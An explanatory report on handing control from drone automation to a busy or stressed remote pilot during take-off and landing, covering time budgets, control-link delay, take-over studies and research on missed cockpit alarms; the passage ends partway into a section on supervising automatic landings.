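# Should an unmanned aircraft hand control to an overloaded pilot during take-off or landing?

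## What a handover is, and why take-off and landing are the hard case

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A remote pilot on the ground supervises or flies it over a control link, the radio connection that carries commands to the aircraft and data back. Nearly all unmanned aircraft have automation, which may only hold the aircraft steady or may fly the whole trip from take-off to landing. When the automation reaches its limits, for example because a sensor fails or the wind exceeds what the designers allowed for, many designs give control to the remote pilot. This transfer of control is called a handover, and the automation's signal for the pilot to take control is called a take-over request.

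Remote pilots also use "handover" to mean passing an aircraft from one control station to another, which has its own hazards. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's review of the human side of remote flying, describes a case in which the receiving station had the power at 80% and the parking brake off, and the aircraft jumped its chocks. This kind of handover moves control between people. Research on handovers from a machine to a person is still limited. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, reviewed 188 publications and kept 52, from healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control as well as aviation.

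### From hand-flying to supervision

In the simplest case, a drone pilot stands in a field, watches the aircraft and moves the sticks. Once the aircraft is out of sight, the pilot depends on instrument readings and perhaps a camera picture, and both arrive late. According to Hobbs, a command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, and the picture of its effect takes about as long to come back. The round trip by satellite can take a second or more. Even delays of less than 100 milliseconds can spoil a task such as keeping an aircraft on a line, so virtually every drone operated out of sight flies itself to some degree, and the pilot supervises it.

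The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft of the US Air Force, went through this change within a few years. A crew near the runway used to launch and land it, while a crew in a distant control station flew the mission. In February 2021 operational test pilots tried a system that has the pilot activate a pre-planned profile and monitor it, as Rio Rosado (2021) reports in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*. By July 2023 students were landing Reapers by satellite. The autopilot can do the job alone, but the Air Force still requires a human crew for safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

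Delivery companies have gone further. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says it makes thousands of home deliveries a day in the United States (DroneXL, *Wing*, 2026). Its pilots have no joystick or live camera picture. They monitor many flights at once, along with weather and other traffic, and respond to alerts. An individual flight needs no human action, according to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. In Australia, one Wing pilot may now oversee up to 50 drones in the air (Warwick, *Australia Leads Wing’s Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*), three times the earlier limit (Unmanned Airspace, *Wing approved to expand drone deliveries in Melbourne*).

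At Flytrex, a competitor in Texas, each pilot watches up to ten drones and trains to take one over if needed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes how one of these pilots intervened when the wind suddenly rose seconds after a take-off, and brought the drone back safely. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a general US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

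### What the remote pilot can and cannot sense

A pilot in a cockpit can feel turbulence, smell smoke and hear the engine change its note, while a remote pilot has almost nothing but screens. Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who did not know the throttle had stuck until the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off. In a real aircraft, the pilot said, you feel the levelling off. Another remote pilot apparently did not know, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. If there is a camera, it may show only a narrow field of view. Mica Endsley, a researcher on human awareness of automated systems, pointed out at a 2018 workshop that the sensors often do not face the direction of flight (National Academies, *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, 2018). Live sound is usually missing too, according to *Remotely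 Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a study of 18 pilots.

Hobbs argues that a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who relies on looking out of the window. This knowledge helps most en route. Landing by hand depends much more on small, fast cues that the aircraft is sinking, drifting or slowing down, and a remote pilot lacks these cues or receives them late.

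### Sharing control and trading it

A handover is a trade, in which a function passes between a person and a machine and only one of them has it at a time. Trading is easy to confuse with sharing, which Inagaki (2003) defines in *Adaptive Automation* as the person and the machine working on the same function at the same time. Power steering is an example of sharing, and so is a car in which the driver steers while the computer holds the speed.

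Many trades of control are routine, and everyone knows in advance roughly when they will happen. Airline pilots usually steer and climb by hand at take-off, often leave both jobs to the automation in cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent. Inagaki also describes an unplanned trade. A crew has prepared an automatic landing from the south when the controller reports a strong change of wind and assigns the opposite runway, which has no equipment for automatic landing and lies beyond mountains. The pilots must switch off the autopilot and fly a stressful approach by hand, but the detour adds at least ten minutes to the flight, and they can use some of that time to prepare. If a sensor fails when the aircraft is just above the runway, there is no such notice. The time budget, which is the time between a take-over request and the last moment at which a correct action still prevents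 harm, may then be close to zero.

It also matters whether the pilot or the machine starts the transfer of control. A pilot who seizes control has already noticed something and has probably formed a plan, as the Flytrex pilot had. A take-over request comes when the machine needs the pilot, whatever the pilot is doing. A pilot can also overrule the machine without flying by hand. ArduPilot's *How to Abort an Autolanding*, from the manual of an autopilot for small aircraft, lists three ways to break off an automatic landing. The pilot can send a go-around command, which makes the aircraft climb away to try again, or briefly push the throttle above 90%. In both cases the automation keeps flying. By default it raises the nose by at least 10 degrees, applies take-off power and climbs to 30 metres. Only the third way, switching to a manual mode, gives the pilot manual control.

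### Who has the last word

Authority is the power to decide which agent, human or machine, controls the aircraft at a given moment. Researchers often place it on a ten-step scale of levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. Inagaki gives it in a simplified form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2–4 | Offers a set of options, narrows it down, or suggests a single one |
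| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the human always, on request, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human |

Up to level 5, the human has final authority because the machine cannot act without approval. From level 6 on, it can. For an overloaded pilot, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because a failure to respond blocks the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on some combat aircraft operates at level 6. It gives a "pull-up" warning, and if the pilot does not react, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. This handover goes in the opposite direction, from human to machine.

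The scale is a simplification. One participant in the National Academies workshop objected that a single line with a slider hides how automated systems differ. An aircraft can be at level 7 for steering and level 4 for choosing a runway, so a level describes one function, not the whole aircraft.

### Workload, stress and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. Suppose a remote pilot is monitoring a landing on a display that shows pitch and roll only as numbers. Pilots told Hobbs that they sometimes write such numbers down to see how they are changing. If an air traffic controller calls at the same time, the pilot has little capacity left for a take-over request.

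Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands that a person feels they may not be able to cope with. It often accompanies high workload, but a supervisor who only has to watch an automatic landing in gusty wind may also be under considerable stress. Time pressure is a common source. Hobbs quotes a pilot who was hurrying to lower the landing gear, pressed the switch next to the correct one and shut down the engine. The layout of the switches clearly contributed to that mistake too.

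Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. On final approach, a remote pilot might read the descent rate on the display, recognise that it is too high for the remaining height, and foresee that the aircraft will hit the ground short of the runway. A pilot can also read the rate correctly without recognising that it is too high or foreseeing the result. A supervisor who has lost situation awareness because the automation was doing the work is "out of the loop". According to Endsley, decades of research show that this becomes more likely as automation becomes more reliable.

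### An automatic take-off, phase by phase

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. Its manual page *Takeoff Mode (Fixed-Wing)* describes a runway take-off in which the software first raises the throttle to its maximum over a set time. During the ground roll it holds the pitch fixed, keeps the wings level and steers along the runway until the aircraft is fast enough to lift its nose. The pilot can nudge the aircraft left or right with the stick while the software keeps steering, which is a case of shared control. In the climb-out the nose comes up, and the software keeps the wings level near the ground so that a wingtip does not strike it. ArduPilot's *TAKEOFF Mode* page describes a similar limit on banking, normally up to a height of 10 metres. The take-off ends at a set altitude, where the aircraft starts to circle.

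The automation might ask the pilot for help at several points during take-off. If an engine falters while the throttle is still rising, stopping is easy, and PX4 shuts the engines down automatically when it detects a failure. Later in the ground roll, the aircraft may be moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. In a large aircraft, the pilot must take the first action to stop by the decision speed, V1; above that speed, the take-off continues. If the aircraft loses track of its position after lift-off, PX4 keeps it climbing with level wings to the set altitude rather than immediately asking the pilot for help. During a hand-launched or catapult take-off, stick movements have no effect, but the pilot can still switch to another flight mode.

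Designers of crewed aircraft have made a similar choice about alarms. Inagaki notes that when an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The designers judged that the crew is better off not knowing about the fire until then.

### An automatic landing, phase by phase

In PX4's *Mission Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, a landing aircraft first flies at its current altitude to a point near the runway. It circles down to the approach altitude, keeps circling until it is in line with the landing point, and then descends along a straight slope. Close to the ground, the software begins the flare, limiting the throttle and raising the nose so that the aircraft sinks gently until it touches down. If the aircraft lands on a runway, it then rolls out.

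Most problems can wait while the aircraft is circling. Unless fuel or battery is low, the automation can alert the pilot and keep the aircraft circling until the pilot understands what is wrong. There is less time on the landing slope. The distance sensor that measures height above the ground may stop giving valid readings, or satellite navigation may place the approach slightly to one side of the runway. The pilot can correct the offset with the stick while the aircraft stays in automatic flight. PX4 can abort the landing without the pilot after a sensor fault, if the user has configured it to, and the pilot can order a go-around at any time on this part of the approach.

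Most of these options end when the flare begins. From then on, PX4 blocks the go-around command for safety and prevents further shifts to the path. The pilot can still switch to a manual mode, but this is risky, according to the manual. The aircraft is slow and nearly on the ground, and a pilot who has only been watching would have to judge its height and sink rate from a delayed picture. A drone with several rotors can often stop and hover instead, which gives the pilot more time for as long as its battery and position data last.

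Take-off and landing are the hard case because the usual way to give a pilot time to catch up, letting the aircraft circle, is partly or wholly unavailable. The human is hardly a safe backup here either. Parush (2006) writes in *Human Errors in UAV Takeoff and Landing* that people still have a critical role in flying unmanned aircraft, and that even someone who has flown model aircraft since childhood can crash an expensive one within seconds.

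### The question and three answers to it

Suppose the automation reaches its limits during take-off or landing, and the remote pilot is unlikely to do the right thing within the time budget because they are too busy or stressed. Should the automation hand over control anyway, or should the aircraft fly a fallback manoeuvre by itself, which is a pre-planned action such as a hold, a return or an emergency landing?

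One view is that the human must always be able to take over, because machines fail too and a person should have final authority. The opposite view is that control should never pass to the pilot during take-off or landing, because a pilot who comes to the problem late, with little capacity to spare, is more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. A third view is that it depends on how much time is left, what state the pilot is in, and how good the fallback manoeuvre is. On this view, a handover is right when the pilot has a better chance of saving the aircraft than the aircraft's own system does, and designers need a way to determine this within seconds.

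## How much time a remote pilot has, and how much is needed

A take-over request helps only if the pilot's response reaches the aircraft while it can still change the outcome. The process has eight steps:

1. The aircraft sends the request.
2. The request travels over the control link to the pilot's station.
3. The pilot notices it.
4. The pilot understands what is wrong.
5. The pilot decides what to do.
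6. The pilot acts, for example by pressing a button or moving the stick.
7. The command travels back over the link.
8. The aircraft responds: the engine builds up power, the nose rises and the descent stops.

A command that arrives just before impact is useless, because the aircraft has no time left for step 8. The time budget therefore ends earlier than the time to impact. If t1 to t8 are the durations of the steps, T is the time from the request to impact and B is the time budget, a handover can work only if

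t1 + t2 + t3 + t4 + t5 + t6 + t7 < B, where B = T − t8.

All eight steps must fit into the time before impact. The action must also be the right one, which the formula does not guarantee.

A fault may begin before the aircraft asks the pilot to take control. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) used a simulated control station in which the heading alarm sounded only when the aircraft was 10 degrees off course, and the lost-link alarm only after five seconds without a signal. Near the ground, the aircraft loses height during such a delay, before the pilot's response time starts.

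Steps 4 and 5 are the hardest to predict. The engineering professor Mary Cummings described a small experiment on this at a 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). People who supervised a drone through a computer did well in normal conditions. A simulated accident that made the situation uncertain could slow them down, but they still did no worse than people flying by hand.

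### The time budget near the ground

An aircraft flying at 60 knots covers about 31 metres per second. On a landing path that slopes down at 3 degrees, it sinks at 31 × sin 3°, or about 1.6 metres per second. Without a flare, it reaches the ground about 37 seconds after passing a height of 60 metres, and about 9 seconds after passing 15 metres.

If the aircraft needs 3 seconds after a go-around command to build up power and stop sinking, a pilot who gets the request at 60 metres has about 34 seconds to get the command through, and one who gets it at 15 metres has about 6 seconds. The software can also set the limit, as PX4 does by blocking go-arounds during the flare. If the flare starts at 5 metres, a pilot who gets the request at 15 metres again has about 6 seconds.

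A multirotor that loses all thrust at 10 metres falls freely and hits the ground after √(2 × 10 / 9.8), or about 1.4 seconds. With no thrust to command, the pilot cannot stop the fall and so has no time in which to act usefully. Even a command that could restart the motors would have to arrive almost at once, because after one second the aircraft has fallen about half the distance and is dropping at nearly 10 metres per second.

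According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, a part that controls fuel flow failed on an MQ-9 Reaper 14 seconds after take-off, and the engine lost most of its torque. The aircraft hit the ground about 30 seconds later. The pilot judged that no suitable airfield was within range, which left only a forced landing. If that judgement was right, it was already too late to save the aircraft, although impact was half a minute away. During the take-off run, near decision speed, a pilot has only one or two seconds to act.

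### Delay on the control link

Hobbs's figure of a tenth of a second each way is for a nearby ground antenna. Satellite control takes longer because the command travels through ground networks and up to a satellite before reaching the aircraft, and the picture returns by the same route. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or up to 2 seconds for the round trip. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, use a range of 0.2 to 10 seconds for the round trip.

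With a delay of 1 second each way, a pilot landing at 60 knots sees the aircraft 31 metres behind its actual position and 1.6 metres too high. By the time a command arrives, the aircraft has sunk another 1.6 metres. From a height of 15 metres, the two delays together take up more than a fifth of the time left before touchdown.

If the pilot only has to order a go-around, the command crosses the link once and the automation flies the manoeuvre, so the link delays it by only a second or two. A pilot flying by hand, however, has to see the effect of each correction before making the next one. US Navy engineers once added delay to simulated landings of two drones, the Pioneer and the Predator, to find the point at which operators lost control. The simulated aircraft crashed hundreds of times. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* quotes David Lampe,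 a Pioneer operator, who gave more input when the aircraft did not respond. All of it then took effect at once, and Lampe overcorrected the other way. By comparison, the pilot of an F/A-18 fighter feels the result of a stick movement within a tenth of a second.

Thirtyacre measured a similar effect in 29 fighter pilots, who flew 348 simulated dogfights with six levels of round-trip delay. The score for a pilot's final position ran from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to +1 (directly behind). In fights that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more their airspeed varied widely because the throttle was delayed too. A landing is much gentler than a dogfight, but it also depends on accurate control of bank and speed, and there is less room for error near the ground.

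### Why some military drones have a local crew

Because of these delays, the US Air Force long used separate crews for take-off and landing. At one base in Southwest Asia, described in McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, a pilot and a sensor operator launched the Predator over a direct radio link and passed it to a crew in the United States. After the mission, that crew flew it back to the airspace near the base, and the local crew landed it. One of the local pilots said that the satellite delay was "not optimal" for taking off and landing, and that the Predator was light and hard to land smoothly in a crosswind.

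A local crew shortens the delay, but its link can fail too. In another MQ-9 accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the local crew lost the link three seconds after a normal touchdown. A loud beep and a red warning alerted them. The aircraft switched to its programmed response for a lost link at high speed and began setting the engine by itself. The Air Force lost property worth $21.5 million.

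Local crews are also expensive to send abroad. They need their own control station and antennas, and Coty and Reedobrien (2024) say they also need specialised pilots and large transport aircraft. The same article reports that a US Marine squadron in Hawaii launched and recovered an MQ-9 over a satellite link in June 2024, the first time an all-Marine crew had done so with a Marine aircraft at a Marine air station. Launch and recovery by satellite is possible because the autopilot makes the fast corrections on board, where there is no link delay.

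Munguia writes in *SLR* that the Air Force wing that flies the Reaper from Nevada plans to end manual take-offs and landings, at a date not yet set. When Munguia wrote, most of the wing's Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft. An officer said in a press release, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that crews at a 2023 exercise were also new to launch and recovery. If the automation disengaged on final approach with no local crew standing by, a pilot with little or no landing practice might have to land by hand over the slow link that local crews were there to avoid.

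### How quickly people respond to a drone's alarm

Few researchers have timed people's responses at a drone control station. Williams tested 32 people for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Half were qualified pilots of crewed aircraft, and none had flown a drone. Each person monitored or steered a simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes, during which there were four failures of the engine or heading control. The correct response was to press a "recovery" button.

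Four of the 16 people in the group without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, while everyone in the group that heard an alarm and engine noise responded in time. Neither flying experience nor the level of automation made a significant difference.

In heading failures, by contrast, three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the drift themselves and pressed the button before any warning appeared, while none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants saw the problem early but waited for the warning with the cursor already over the button. An alarm that can help people who are not watching a reading can therefore also delay the response of people who are.

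Williams's test was much easier than a real handover. The aircraft was in cruise, and the participants had been told which button matched each failure, so steps 4 and 5 took almost no thought. Even so, a quarter of the silent group missed a time limit close to the 6 seconds a pilot has at 15 metres in the landing example.

A larger experiment set a similar limit for a harder task. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), 400 people watched online videos of a simulated drone getting into difficulty. When the take-over request came, they had 7 seconds to decide what to do, while a timer on the screen counted down. Participants needed no flying experience. The researchers chose 7 seconds as a limit they considered reasonable, so it does not show how long a working remote pilot needs.

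In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances*, observers watched an automated drone under controlled disturbances and could trigger an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance affected whether they did so, but hardly changed their reaction times. Designers should therefore not assume that people will react faster when a situation is more alarming.

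In cruise, designers can allow for slow responses by warning the pilot in stages. Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, tested a system whose two highest alert levels, caution and warning, indicate how soon the pilot must act to stay clear of other aircraft. The last 9 seconds of a landing leave little time for two stages of warning.

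### What driving studies add

Researchers have studied take-overs far more often in cars than in unmanned aircraft. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from the request, or the appearance of a hazard, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

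Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. A measured take-over time is therefore not always the shortest time a person could manage. Comparisons within the same experiments show what else makes a difference:

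| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

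The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. Williams also found that sound signals had an advantage for engine failures.

A driver who has touched the controls has only begun to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. In one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, less than 7 seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. In another, 10 seconds was judged adequate. Both figures are far above the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds.

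Nearly all of these 129 experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, compared the simulator results with 1,143 take-overs reported by four car manufacturers. The reported take-overs took only 1.14 seconds on average, so simulators may make people look slower than they are on the road.

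Several differences make a drone handover harder than these figures suggest. Unlike a remote pilot, a driver can look up at the road, feels the vehicle move and has no link delay. A car can usually slow down or stop while the driver works out what is happening, but an aeroplane on final approach must keep its speed to stay in the air. A remote pilot who watches several drones must also find out which one needs help. Hobbs, in Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, adds that people do not monitor automation well when little is happening, and that a sudden emergency can startle them.

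Training should shorten a remote pilot's response, since drivers were a second faster after just one earlier take-over and remote pilots can practise many times. Pilots may also be expecting trouble during a landing, whereas a driver may be reading or watching a film. The driving figures are therefore a reasonable rough guide to steps 3 to 6, with the link delay added. High workload can lengthen the response further, and the driving figures are not enough to conclude that a handover during landing is safe.

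### Why averages mislead

If a designer sets the time budget equal to the average take-over time, many people will be too slow. Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Liang and colleagues warn that a budget based on the average puts these slow responders in danger, and Martens and Zhang note that collisions happen among the outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average take-over time also had a wider spread (r = 0.82), so the problem grows as tasks get harder.

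In the landing example, the budget at 15 metres was about 6.3 seconds before rounding. A local link with a round trip of 0.2 seconds leaves the pilot 6.1 seconds for steps 3 to 6, and a satellite link with a round trip of 2 seconds leaves 4.3 seconds. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers with no other task to distract them took over in an urgent situation in heavy traffic. The average time they needed, 3.52 seconds (standard deviation 1.17 seconds), is within both limits.

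If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for data with a long tail, about 3% of people would be too late over the local link and about 22% over the satellite link. The satellite link's extra 1.8 seconds of delay would make failure roughly seven times as likely, although the average driver would still be in time. These percentages are based on drivers and a simplified landing, so they are not a forecast for remote pilots. They show that a designer needs to know what share of pilots will respond in time, including on a bad day, and how many failures are acceptable.

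Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that adapts to the driver: the predicted take-over time plus a buffer. They also warn that drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm. A car designer can often choose when to send the request, whereas on final approach, height and sink rate limit the time available. The aircraft can request a take-over higher up, when it can still hold to gain time, but at 15 metres it can give the pilot no more than a few seconds.

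### Calculating how long the aircraft can wait

An aircraft can calculate in flight how much time is available to act and compare it with the expected delay in the pilot's command. Tabassum and Bai designed such a system for a drone that meets another aircraft in cruise. Both the drone's computer and its remote pilot can choose a manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but the pilot's command may arrive late.

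Before the flight, a computer divides possible encounters into thousands of situations, according to the other aircraft's position, speed and direction, and calculates how long the drone can wait in each one before manoeuvring to avoid it. The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a way of choosing actions when the next situation is partly random. Each second of waiting adds a small reward to the score and subtracts a penalty that grows as the two aircraft get closer. An avoiding manoeuvre scores zero, so the drone should wait as long as the expected score for waiting is above zero. The waiting time was 5 to 10 seconds in most situations and ranged from 1 to 40 seconds overall. It was shorter when the aircraft met head-on.

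In flight, the drone waits for the pilot only if it can wait at least 4 seconds and does not predict coming too close to the other aircraft within a set period. Otherwise it manoeuvres by itself. If the pilot's command arrives too late to be safe, the computer looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose.

Tabassum and Bai tested the system in 10,000 simulated encounters, using a computer model in place of a human pilot. The drone received about 16% more pilot commands than without the waiting rule, and no near-collisions occurred. The calculated waiting time is an average over the different ways an encounter could unfold, so some encounters become dangerous sooner. The second condition, the check for a predicted close approach, is meant to detect these.

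The same comparison could be made during a landing, but the drone in these simulations holds its course while it waits. On the landing slope, that brings it 1.6 metres closer to the ground every second.

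## How workload and stress affect whether the pilot notices and reacts

High workload and stress can both stop a pilot from noticing a take-over request. Take-over times don't capture this failure because they come only from people who respond, and a few extra seconds in the time budget may not prevent it. Workload and stress can also leave a pilot who has heard the alarm unable to understand it, choose an action or carry it out (steps 4 to 6 of the response). Designers need to know which step fails, because a louder alarm may help the pilot notice the request but make it harder to think.

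### How tasks compete for attention

Designers often use sounds for urgent warnings. Pilots can hear a sound without looking up, as *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* points out, but noticing it still takes some attention. According to load theory, which *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* summarises, a demanding task leaves a person little or no mental capacity for sounds that are not part of the task.

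Suppose a remote pilot is landing a drone by hand in gusty wind. The pilot keeps checking speed, height and position while working out the next correction. An alarm from a second drone reaches the pilot's ears, but the brain does not process it enough for the pilot to become aware of it. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, which Fabre, Peysakhovich and Causse define as a tendency to remain unaware of unexpected but perfectly audible sounds. Inattentional deafness impairs noticing, which is step 3.

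Competing tasks can also interfere with the later steps. To understand an alarm, the pilot has to keep several facts in mind, such as which aircraft sent it, how high that aircraft is and what the automation was doing. Working memory holds only a few items for a short time, so a pilot who has just heard a new altitude from an air traffic controller may hear the alarm but lose track of one of these facts. Even a pilot who understands the alarm cannot take manual control of that aircraft while flying another by hand.

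Brain scans give some idea of how the deafness arises. For *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, researchers scanned people as they flew a difficult simulated course and pressed a button whenever they noticed an alarm. When they missed an alarm, two areas at the front of the brain were more active than when they heard one, and one of these areas had a weaker connection to the areas that process sound. The same two areas were more active when they missed a gate on the course. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) suggests that these areas protect the main task by holding back everything else. If so, deafness to alarms is a side effect of concentrating on flying, and telling pilots to concentrate harder would not prevent it.

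Load theory has had mixed results in the laboratory. In an experiment described in *The unnoticed zoo*, 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only 7 did during a hard one. Other researchers then ran four experiments in which the main task was listening, and found no such effect. *The effect of working memory load on inattentional deafness during aeronautical decision-making* (2023) sets out a rival theory, which predicts that a full working memory makes people worse at shutting out distractions, so they might hear an alarm more easily. The kind of load probably matters, and experiments with pilots are a better guide than theory.

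### Experiments on missed alarms

The best-known of these experiments come from Frédéric Dehais and colleagues in Toulouse. For *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), 28 pilots of light aircraft each flew two landings in a simulator, one in calm weather and one with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. In both, an alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to ULaval nouvelles' *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). All 28 noticed the alarm in calm weather, but 11 (39.3%) did not report it or react properly in the windshear.

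The order of the landings made a large difference. Only three of the 11 had flown the calm landing first and heard the alarm there, while the other eight had started with the windshear. Practice with a particular alarm therefore seems to help pilots notice it later under pressure, and remote pilots could get this practice in a simulator.

Dehais and colleagues later tested 13 pilots in a motion simulator for *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* (2019). The pilots had to respond to alarm tones mixed in with other tones, and in the difficult scenario they missed 57.7% of the alarms. The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms* describes what is apparently the same experiment, in which smoke filled the cockpit and the pilots had to make an emergency landing. Before the flight, the researchers measured each pilot's working memory and how strongly vision dominated over hearing,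 and only visual dominance predicted how many alarms a pilot missed. This is worrying for remote flying, where the pilot works almost entirely from screens.

Callan and colleagues ran the experiment in flight, with thirteen pilots and student pilots who had about 100 flight hours on average. Each flew a small aeroplane for about an hour with an instructor. They heard about 900 short sounds, a fifth of which were alarms, and had to press a button on the control stick for each alarm. Meanwhile the instructor kept them busy with simulated engine failures, low circuits and a grass airstrip that was hard to find. The pilots missed 38% of the alarms on average, and individual pilots missed between 16% and 65%. When they missed an alarm, the aircraft was on average descending, with its nose lower and its wings banked more steeply than when they heard one.

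The response times from these flights can help set a time budget. Pilots who heard an alarm pressed the button after 0.79 seconds on average. Callan and colleagues counted a response after more than two seconds as a miss, but only three or four of each pilot's roughly 70 misses were late responses. Under high workload, most misses were alarms the pilot never responded to. The automation could repeat the request. If each alarm had an independent 38% chance of going unheard, a pilot would miss two in a row about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a hard manoeuvre can last longer than the gap between two alarms.

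Pilots may also hear an alarm and choose to ignore it. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which pilots stop trusting a system that has given many false alarms. Distrust cannot easily explain the windshear result, because the same pilots all reacted in calm weather. The brain recordings from the flights also count against distrust. Responses to missed and heard alarms already differed between 0.12 and 0.23 seconds after the sound began, which is very early for a deliberate decision to ignore the alarm.

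These miss rates don't predict how often remote pilots would miss alarms. Callan and colleagues left out five people, some of them because they had missed too few alarms, so 38% may be too high. The simple tones in two of the experiments had no consequences for the flight, so a pilot might reasonably put flying first. Most importantly, the pilots who missed so many alarms were flying by hand. A remote pilot who is only watching an automatic landing has more attention to spare, unless another aircraft or a radio call demands it.

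The design of an alarm can affect whether the pilot notices it. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated flying task with one, two or three different tones in the background. Both the mental load and the number of tones affected how well they detected alarms, so a control station with a different sound for every fault may make each sound easier to miss. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports that people under high workload miss fewer alarms when the sounds are harsh and fluctuate rapidly.

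### Narrowed attention and startle

Under stress, people tend to concentrate on whatever seems most threatening and take in less of everything else. A remote pilot who sees a drone drifting off the runway's centre line may stare at the drift and stop checking the airspeed. As the drone slows, the pilot may miss the low-speed warning, which is a failure at step 3. A pilot who notices the warning may still keep correcting the drift because that was the original plan, which is a failure at step 5. Narrowed attention can help when the drift is the main problem, but it does harm when the automation hands over because of something else.

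Startle, by contrast, leaves step 3 intact but impairs steps 4 to 6. A sudden loud noise sets off a reflex in which the eyes blink, the muscles tense and the heart beats faster. The reflex usually lasts about a second, during which a hand on the control stick may jerk. The pilot then has to work out what happened, which can take several more seconds if the event was unexpected. In the landing example at 15 metres, where the pilot has about 6 seconds, losing two or three of them could make the response too late.

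The alarm itself can add to the stress. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* notes that many pilots' immediate reaction to a harsh alarm is to look for a way to silence it, instead of analysing what it means. The harsh sounds that overcome inattentional deafness could have this drawback, so designers should test whether pilots understand and act on them as well as whether they notice them.

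There is much better evidence for the effects of workload than for those of stress. A windshear landing and a smoke-filled cockpit are both difficult and frightening, so these experiments cannot show whether workload or stress made pilots miss the alarms. In the real flights, pilots rated their workload between 4 and 7 on a seven-point scale but did not rate their stress. To isolate stress, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only what is at stake, for example by telling some remote pilots that people are below the aircraft. Remote pilots may feel less stress than pilots in a cockpit because their own lives are not in danger, but they may still be stressed because they can be responsible for an expensive aircraft and for people on the ground.

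### Supervising an automatic take-off or landing

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how people react when they watch an aircraft take off and land by itself. The aircraft was a small two-seater that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Ribbit, the company that develops its automation, tested it for about 200 hours between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed the videos and flight data to estimate how much they had trusted the automation at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control, which the paper calls the trust threshold. A person took over when their trust was below the threshold.

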